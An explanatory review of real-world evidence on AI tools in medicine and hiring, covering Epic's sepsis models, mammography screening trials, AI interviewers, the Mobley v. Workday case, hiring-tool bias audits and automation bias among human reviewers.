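The first version of the sepsis model included antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that raises its score at that point can look accurate without giving any early warning. Michigan researchers tested this by giving the model only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. Its accuracy was then no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

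*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. The program was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients got lower scores. At the score that enrolled a patient automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of the enrolled group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

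The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A hospital that compared the program's predictions with actual bills would have found nothing wrong, no matter how many patients it included. More training data wouldn't have helped. The developers needed the program to predict something other than cost, such as a patient's number of chronic illnesses.

A model can also have the right target but learn a clue that works only in the hospitals that supplied its data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. About 34% of their X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking the images only by which of the two places they came from gave an AUC of 0.86. A network could easily use this difference,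 because details such as the metal markers technicians place in the picture vary between hospitals. The researchers trained one network to recognise the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

The pneumonia network, trained on images from two sources, had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from those sources and 0.82 on images from a third, in Indiana. External validation exposed this mistake because the clue was useless in Indiana. It would not have exposed the mistake in the cost program if the second hospital had also used cost as its measure of illness.

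### Epic's second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Three large validations appeared in 2026:

- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.
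- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, around Boston, without showing clinicians the scores.
- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same for 31,951 visits at Tufts Medicine, also around Boston, but with a version that nobody had retrained on local patients.

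| Place | Version | AUC per visit | Sensitivity | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | First | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% | 7% to 14% |
| Four health systems | Second, retrained | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Mass General Brigham | Second, retrained | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts | Second, not retrained | 0.86 | 62% | 15% |

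The second version performed better than the first on the same patients at all four health systems. Its scores also add information beyond what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

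Hospitals still can't copy each other's alert thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers its scores unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the tool caught about 42% of cases there, although an early warning probably matters less for someone who arrives visibly ill.

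The AUCs also make predicting sepsis look easier than it is. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning is most useful, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all visits.

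Another problem is that most studies judge a whole hospital visit by its highest score, whereas a nurse gets the alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two approaches. The model gave six false alerts for every true one when judged by visit, but about 24 when the researchers checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to spare the staff, lowered the AUC further to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been right.

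Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over eight hours and got an AUC of 0.84. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUC for each hour since admission and averaged the results. This is a harder test because a model can't raise its score just by predicting higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

The number of sepsis cases depends on the definition used. In the same visits at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under the definition Epic had used for training, 3,881 under a definition for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one based on the federal quality measure. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the three definitions. A company and its critics can therefore report different figures for the same model and patients without either making a mistake.

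A review of 22 validations of Epic's tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for sepsis, below the company's own figures, and Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). These older results matter because more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite.

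### When patients or habits change

A hospital's own validation can go out of date. When COVID-19 reached the United States, 24 hospitals using the first Epic model cancelled planned operations, and their patient numbers fell by 35%. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts still rose by 43%. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient as before. Nurses at Michigan Medicine found the number untenable, and the hospital paused the alerts.

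The remaining patients were much sicker than people waiting for a new knee, so even a perfect model would have raised more alerts. The increase therefore may not mean that the model became less accurate. A count of alerts can't show which explanation is right, but a hospital can use it to see when it needs to investigate. The model's performance may change little in calmer times. Dutta and colleagues checked the second version weekly from March to August 2024 and detected no decline, though they covered less than six months and a hospital may use the tool for years.

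A tool can also alter the records that researchers later use to judge it. Under the definition Epic used for training, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. A false alarm may prompt a doctor to order both, and it is then recorded as a correct prediction. Conversely, a correct alert may be recorded as a false alarm if early treatment prevents the organ damage that would have confirmed it. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the second version went live, which is reassuring. The two Boston studies avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

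### Deaths before and after an alert

None of these validations shows whether fewer patients die when hospitals use the tools, but several before-and-after studies and similar comparisons suggest that fewer do. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that in 2021 Epic pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in which sepsis deaths were 4% lower with its system. Cheng (2026) describes similar findings for an alert that automatically calls a hospital's emergency team (*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality among inpatients*).

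*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports a much larger effect. It compared 86,884 hospital stays before one health system showed Epic's scores to clinicians with 14,254 stays afterwards. The researchers used the earlier data to predict that 1.82% of patients would have died without the model. The observed death rate was 1.21%, a third lower.

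It is hard to believe that sepsis alerts caused such a large fall in deaths. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Antibiotic use and the number of sepsis cases also fell, as one would expect if the later patients were healthier. The second period ran only from late August to late December, so it missed most of the winter. The model may well have reduced deaths, but probably not by this much.

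Researchers have also looked for a benefit by comparing patients whose doctors responded quickly to an alert with those whose doctors didn't. One such study covered TREWS, a different sepsis warning system, and included 6,877 patients at five hospitals. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between the patients. But doctors may respond faster on quiet wards or when the diagnosis is obvious, and researchers can adjust only for recorded differences.

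### Randomised trials of alerts and feedback

Trials give firmer but more modest results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two in emergency departments. In one, with 598 sepsis patients, a warning in the patient's record also notified a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. In the other, at a hospital in Thailand, alerts raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

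*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether doctors would follow the federal standard for sepsis treatment more often if a language model measured their care in near real time and they received feedback. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but that intensive care admissions and deaths within 30 days didn't change significantly. The trial covered only 301 patients, too few to settle whether the feedback helped patients survive. If half were in each group and the feedback had cut deaths from 15% to 10%, a trial of this size would have missed the improvement about three times in four.

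Sometimes a tool gives good advice but has no measurable effect. An emergency department tried SHAKED, an assistant built on several language models, for four weeks in one of two parallel units, with 1,138 patients in total. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled answers appropriate, yet patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units (Yesil, 2026, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*). Doctors' use of it fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds of opening it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. The study wasn't described as a randomised trial, but low use alone would be enough to hide a moderate benefit.

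*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports a randomised trial of software that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and alerts staff to patients at high risk. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart problems when the alerts were on and 2.4% when they were off. Few patients died, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 44% to 99%. The high-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, which makes it easier to believe that the alerts saved some of them.

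### AI in breast cancer screening

The MASAI trial, the largest of AI in cancer screening, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022 to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read each image. In the other group, software gave each image a risk score, sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. The software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

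Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
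| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reproduces a press release that describes a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial didn't establish this reduction. A gap at least as large as the one observed, 93 interval cancers against 82, would arise by chance about 41% of the time, and the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading wouldn't raise the rate by 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded. That is already a good result for a method that removes almost half the reading work.

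The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared over the next two years. Most of the other 65 would presumably have stayed hidden until the next screening or never caused symptoms. Finding a dangerous cancer two years sooner can save a patient's life, but treating patients for harmless cancers hurts them without benefiting them. The next screening round should help distinguish these cases, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if AI mostly finds them earlier.

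The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A hospital with other machines or less experienced radiologists would need to do its own validation before expecting the same results.

### Why mammography went better than sepsis

About 30% of the women whom AI-supported screening recalled in Sweden had cancer, whereas only 12% of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis. Cancer was much rarer, affecting about 0.8% of the Swedish women, while sepsis affected 7% of Michigan's patients, and this would normally lead to a larger share of false alarms in Sweden. The difference comes from specificity, which was 98.5% in Sweden and 83% at Michigan.

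The Swedish figure is for radiologists working with software. At least one radiologist read every image, as they would have without the software, so its marks went to an expert who was already examining the image and had a decision to make. Sepsis alerts also go to trained people, but they interrupt other work at all hours. Keeping a human reader is therefore not enough by itself. It also seems to matter whether the tool adds or removes work, and whether a particular person is responsible for responding, as the pharmacist was in the emergency department trial.

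The tasks also differ. A mammogram is a standard image taken at a planned time to answer one question, and a tissue sample can usually show whether the answer was right. A sepsis score depends on which tests the staff happened to order and when the results came back. Experts can't agree on how many patients had sepsis, and the count falls by more than half when the definition changes, so developers can hardly train or check a model well.

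No trial has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't certain which matter most. The electrocardiogram trial fits the pattern, since it also combined a standard recording, a narrow question and an undisputed outcome. The X-ray study is a reason not to rely on the pattern too much, because its network also had a narrow task and standard images but still learned to use the hospital as a clue.

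### What incident reports record

Trials and validations cover only a few of the tools in use. For the rest, the main public evidence of harm is recalls and incident reports. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall doesn't prove that a patient came to harm, and it may only require a software correction, as with Waymo's cars. The other 890 devices had no recalls, but they may not all work well.

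The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, while 148 didn't contain enough information to tell. The reporting form suits failures like a stopped pump or a broken wire, but a doctor who receives a wrong risk score may not know that it was wrong, or even that a machine-learning system produced it.

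In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, expanded its reporting network to let healthcare providers report errors and risks involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). This should reveal more kinds of failure, including some from software that US law exempts from medical-device rules. The reports won't provide failure rates, because they don't include the number of patients for whom the same tool worked.

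People also have to notice an error before they can report it, and omissions are easy to overlook. When a sepsis model gives no alert and the patient gets worse, the records show a patient with sepsis and no sign of a malfunction. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases at Michigan only because they checked every hospital stay, including those without an alert.

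## Hiring tools in use: field trials, audits and court records

Employers can't check a hiring tool the way researchers checked the sepsis model at Michigan, because they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

### Why success among those hired proves little

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs. The employer hires the 100 with the highest scores, and 80 of them do well. Whether this is a good result depends on the other 900:

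| | Few good applicants | Many good applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would do well | 300 | 800 |
| Hired, and did well | 80 | 80 |
| Rejected, but would have done well | 220 | 720 |
| Good hires expected from a lottery | 30 | 80 |

The tool is far better than a lottery when few applicants are good, but it is no better when many are, and the employer is then paying for random choices. The employer's own records look the same in both cases, and the employer can't count the tool's mistakes in either. Most of the good applicants are rejected because there are only 100 jobs, so even a perfect tool would reject 200 of the 300 good applicants in the first case.

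Retraining the tool on the employer's own hires can make this worse, because it adds no information about the kinds of people the tool rejects. *Decision Traces* (2026) cites 2021 research finding that firms try unfamiliar types of candidates too rarely and so miss better hires. It also cites the best-known early failure, an internal Amazon recruiting tool that reproduced gender bias from past hiring data and was later abandoned, as the journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported in 2018.

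Researchers can partly solve the problem by randomly assigning applicants to different hiring procedures and counting how many hires from each procedure stay in the job. They can also follow all applicants, including the rejected ones, into jobs elsewhere.

### A trial of AI interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a randomized trial at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. Of these applicants, 40,103 were randomly assigned to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, and applicants also took a language and reasoning test. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed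 the results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants assigned | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

Chance can't plausibly explain any of these differences. For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 80 more employees who stayed at least a month. Because the groups were alike on average, the applicants with human interviewers should have included about 80 similar people per 10,000 whom the firm failed to hire. The trial therefore revealed mistaken rejections that the firm's ordinary records could not show.

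In both groups, about 82% of the people who started work stayed a month. The AI interviews thus produced more hires, who were about as likely to stay. In a survey, 48% of the firm's recruiters had expected AI interviews to lower retention, and only 13% had expected them to raise it.

One likely reason is that the AI asked about more topics. It covered at least ten of the 14 in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. But recruiters also judged the AI's interviews from recordings and transcripts, after conducting the other interviews themselves, and they may be more generous to applicants they haven't spoken to. Reviewing an AI interview also took them about twice as long, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

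The AI group did better even though 5% of its interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems. One month is a short time to judge an employee, but a later version of the study by Jabarian and Henkel (2026) reports no decline in the productivity of those hired. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the trial covered only one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study, thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. Most importantly, the trial provides no evidence about tools that reject applicants by themselves, because the AI only asked the questions.

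Of the applicants who could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up analysis in which employers treat this choice as a sign of ability. In the researchers' model, weaker applicants do worse under these conditions than they would if interviewers were assigned at random.

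### What other trials add

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. In the first, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only the résumés and an automatic résumé score, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had picked them. The managers passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it.

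The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points. In the second trial, which started with 34,493 applicants, the gap was 20 points, but chance could explain it. Passing an interview also reflects only the interviewer's opinion of the applicant, and the trials didn't measure how anyone performed at work.

For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of technology jobs in the United States and had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score 1,019 recorded interviews. A year later, they checked the applicants' LinkedIn profiles, regardless of score. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the human score.

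Neither score predicts well whether an individual applicant will find a new job. The AI score explained about 2% of the variation in who found one, and the human score explained 0.6%. Most of the 100 largest American companies use the same AI tool, so it may have influenced some of those hiring decisions, which could account for part of the AI score's advantage.

Human interviewers are still a low standard for comparison. Recruiters' scores for an applicant's later answers closely followed their score for the first, which suggests that the later answers added little to the first impression. The AI's scores for different answers were much less alike. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the working day. Men made up 59% of the applicants, 63% of the recruiters' top-scoring quarter and 48% of the AI's. In an earlier study by Cowgill, which Aka and colleagues cite, a machine-learning tool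 that screened résumés also selected better candidates than human reviewers did.

Good applicants can drop out before completing an automated interview, and an employer that looks only at completed interviews won't notice the loss. In Aka and colleagues' trials, about 75% of the people invited to an AI interview didn't complete it. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, asking for a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. Recorded interviews also put off the most qualified applicants, and women more than men.

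*AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali et al., 2026), a trial registered in August, may provide better evidence on résumé screening. It will randomly assign applicants to AI screening and measure the quality of the employees hired.

### Mobley v. Workday

These trials cover tools whose makers or users agreed to a test. Lawsuits can reveal information about other tools. The most closely watched case is against Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Workday wasn't the employer, so Mobley argues that it is liable as the employers' "agent" (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

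The case now centres on three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new one. The dispute over them stands as follows:

| Issue | The plaintiffs allege | Workday replies | The court has ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Workday acts as the employers' agent | It only sells software, and employers make the decisions | The claims may proceed (July 2024) |
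| Age | The tools disadvantage people over 40 | There is no evidence that the tools scored most of those who joined | Applicants may join a collective case for now (May 2025) |
| Disability | The software picks up signs of disability, such as gaps in employment | It looks only at job qualifications | The claim may proceed (June 2026) |
| Race and sex | The tools disadvantage Black applicants and women | It looks only at job qualifications | These claims remain, but the judge dismissed one about Asian Americans on procedural grounds (June 2026) |

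None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate. The judge, Rita Lin, certified the age claim only preliminarily on May 16, 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for preliminary certification is low. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026 Lin also ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims. By September the plaintiffs were seeking a broader class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

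On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the class action and break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, which Lin will consider at a hearing on March 9, 2027.

According to the filings, more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and each decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them up. Of the roughly 600 employers that rejected or ignored the plaintiffs, only 112 had switched on at least one of these features. Sellers mentions 1.1 billion rejections through Workday's software, but this figure counts rejected applications whether or not AI rejected them. Even a rejection within minutes may come from a fixed rule, such as a required licence, rather than a learned score.

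Candidate Skills Match labels each applicant "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the 2025 certification order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions, so the court would have to look at each job separately. But if recruiters open only the "strong" applications, any lower label works as a rejection. How much the labels matter depends on how often recruiters read applications marked "low", and Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't include that figure.

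Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from employers both with and without the features. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people join such a case after employers have rejected them. A fair comparison would need the pass rates of all applicants. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include anyone's age, and their expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If so, nobody can yet calculate from these data whether older applicants did worse.

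### Compulsory audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to make employers check for unequal outcomes before anyone sues. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, based on selection rate ratios, and to tell candidates about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could in principle cost an employer more than $500,000.

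Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that in a December 2025 audit the state comptroller called the city's first two years of enforcing the law "ineffective". City staff had sent complaints to the wrong place and had checked the published bias audits only superficially. The responsible department has agreed to follow most of the comptroller's recommendations. Applicants often can't tell that a tool rejected them, and until the department makes these changes, a lack of complaints or fines is little evidence that employers comply.

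Even a well-enforced audit can miss discrimination if it pools different jobs. Suppose a tool passes 70% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, but 50% of White applicants for each. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, the tool passes half of each group. The ratio of Black to White pass rates is then 1 overall, but 0.6 for finance jobs.

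In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined data from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Overall, the company's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data fell below the threshold for Black applicants by more than chance would explain.

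Black applicants sent about 26% of their applications to positions with such a gap, even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model and the games contain no names or career histories. The figures are somewhat uncertain because only 40% of applicants stated their race. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the models had recommended them as often as the most favoured group.

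### When many employers use the same vendor

Researchers can also use the pymetrics data to test whether one vendor's mistakes can lead several employers to reject the same person. If k employers each reject a share r of applicants independently, the chance that they all reject a given applicant is rᵏ, but if they use copies of one model, the chance remains r.

On average, pymetrics advised against 41.8% of applications. The table compares the share of people rejected everywhere with what one would expect if every position rejected 41.8% independently:

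| Number of applications | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4% |

This simple calculation exaggerates the effect if frequent applicants choose more selective positions. But Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

Part of the explanation is that forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one company was also rejected by the others that used the same model. Pymetrics also stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would therefore have the same poor results in every application during that time.

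Repeated rejection is sometimes correct, since ten employers should all reject someone unsuited to all ten jobs. To examine this, the researchers ran every applicant through every model and found that each applicant would have been recommended by at least one. But an applicant would need to send 25 applications to reduce the chance that all are rejected to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

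The pymetrics study also looked at the earlier experiment with about 83,000 applications to large companies, where rejections did look independent. This comparison is less convincing because the applicants in that experiment were fictitious and had similar qualifications, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. The pymetrics study also didn't measure job performance, so nobody knows how many of the repeated rejections it found were wrong.

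Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared model need not leave more people without work. Suppose two firms hire one person each, in turn, from three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, a given candidate comes last and gets no job in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, the same candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs. The chance is one in three either way, because one of the three candidates always goes without a job.

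This is right about the total, but it covers only one round of hiring. If the same three people compete for two new jobs every year for five years, a shared and unchanging ranking leaves the same person out every time, possibly because of a single error. With new, independent rankings each year, the number of rejections is the same, but the chance that a given person misses out all five times is one in 243.

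Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by a different objection, that separate models make different mistakes and together use more information about the candidates than one model does. A shared model that combined several others could keep this advantage, though they aren't sure this is practical. They also think discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all decisions come from one model. However, this requires someone outside the company to get access to its results, as Bommasani and colleagues did with pymetrics.

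## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Workday argues that recruiters, not its software, make the hiring decisions. Hospitals make a similar argument when they require a doctor to sign an AI-written note, as do car makers when they tell drivers to watch the road. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

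Human review is a defence only if reviewers notice when the software is wrong. Researchers can test this by planting known errors in its output and counting how many the reviewers correct. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one should reject it. It can cause what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls errors of commission, such as following a wrong diagnosis, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a problem because the software gave no warning.

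### How many errors a reviewer can remove

Suppose software is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer corrects 60% of the errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and the reviewer corrects 30, so the error rate falls to 2%. But the reviewer may also spoil some of the 950 correct answers. Overturning 1% of them adds about 10 new errors, and the rate is then about 3%. In general,

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

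where e is the software's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and o is the share of correct answers the reviewer overturns. In this example, the review does no good once o reaches about 3.2%.

The more accurate the software, the fewer correct answers a reviewer can overturn before adding more errors than they remove. If 0.5% of the software's answers are wrong and the reviewer corrects 60% of those, overturning just over 0.3% of the correct answers is enough to make the results worse.

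### Doctors who check AI-written notes

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial that counted errors a language model made by itself, which is more realistic than planting them. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving an emergency department to receive either a discharge document that staff assembled from a standard template or one that a language model drafted for a doctor to check. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

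| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) |

Doctors corrected 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%. The difference between the two kinds of error is too large to put down to chance, and it makes sense because a made-up symptom stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation corresponds to something in the record. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so an edit is poor evidence that someone checked a document thoroughly.

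The trial found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, but by the 3/n rule, up to about 5% of AI-drafted records could still contain one.

Editing can also make a draft worse. JUCM, a journal for urgent care doctors, reported on a South Korean study of 50 emergency cases in which six physicians edited notes drafted by AI. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, while the unedited drafts scored 4.34. The drop is small, and the edited notes were still more complete than those the physicians wrote themselves, which scored 4.03.

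The best evidence in favour of review comes from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists who used AMIE noticed most of its hallucinations and made fewer errors overall in their assessments. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The lower number of errors is more convincing than this figure, which includes only the hallucinations they noticed and so could be below the true rate.

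### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment with planted errors. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
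|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones probably helped the radiologists with some of the other mammograms. Measuring the harm requires a comparison with readings made without any suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides one for brain scans, which nine doctors read with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced doctors found nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with AI. Very experienced doctors found nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

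More training also seemed to protect doctors in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents. But *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* found no significant difference by experience. Experience probably helps, though in Dratsch's experiment even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

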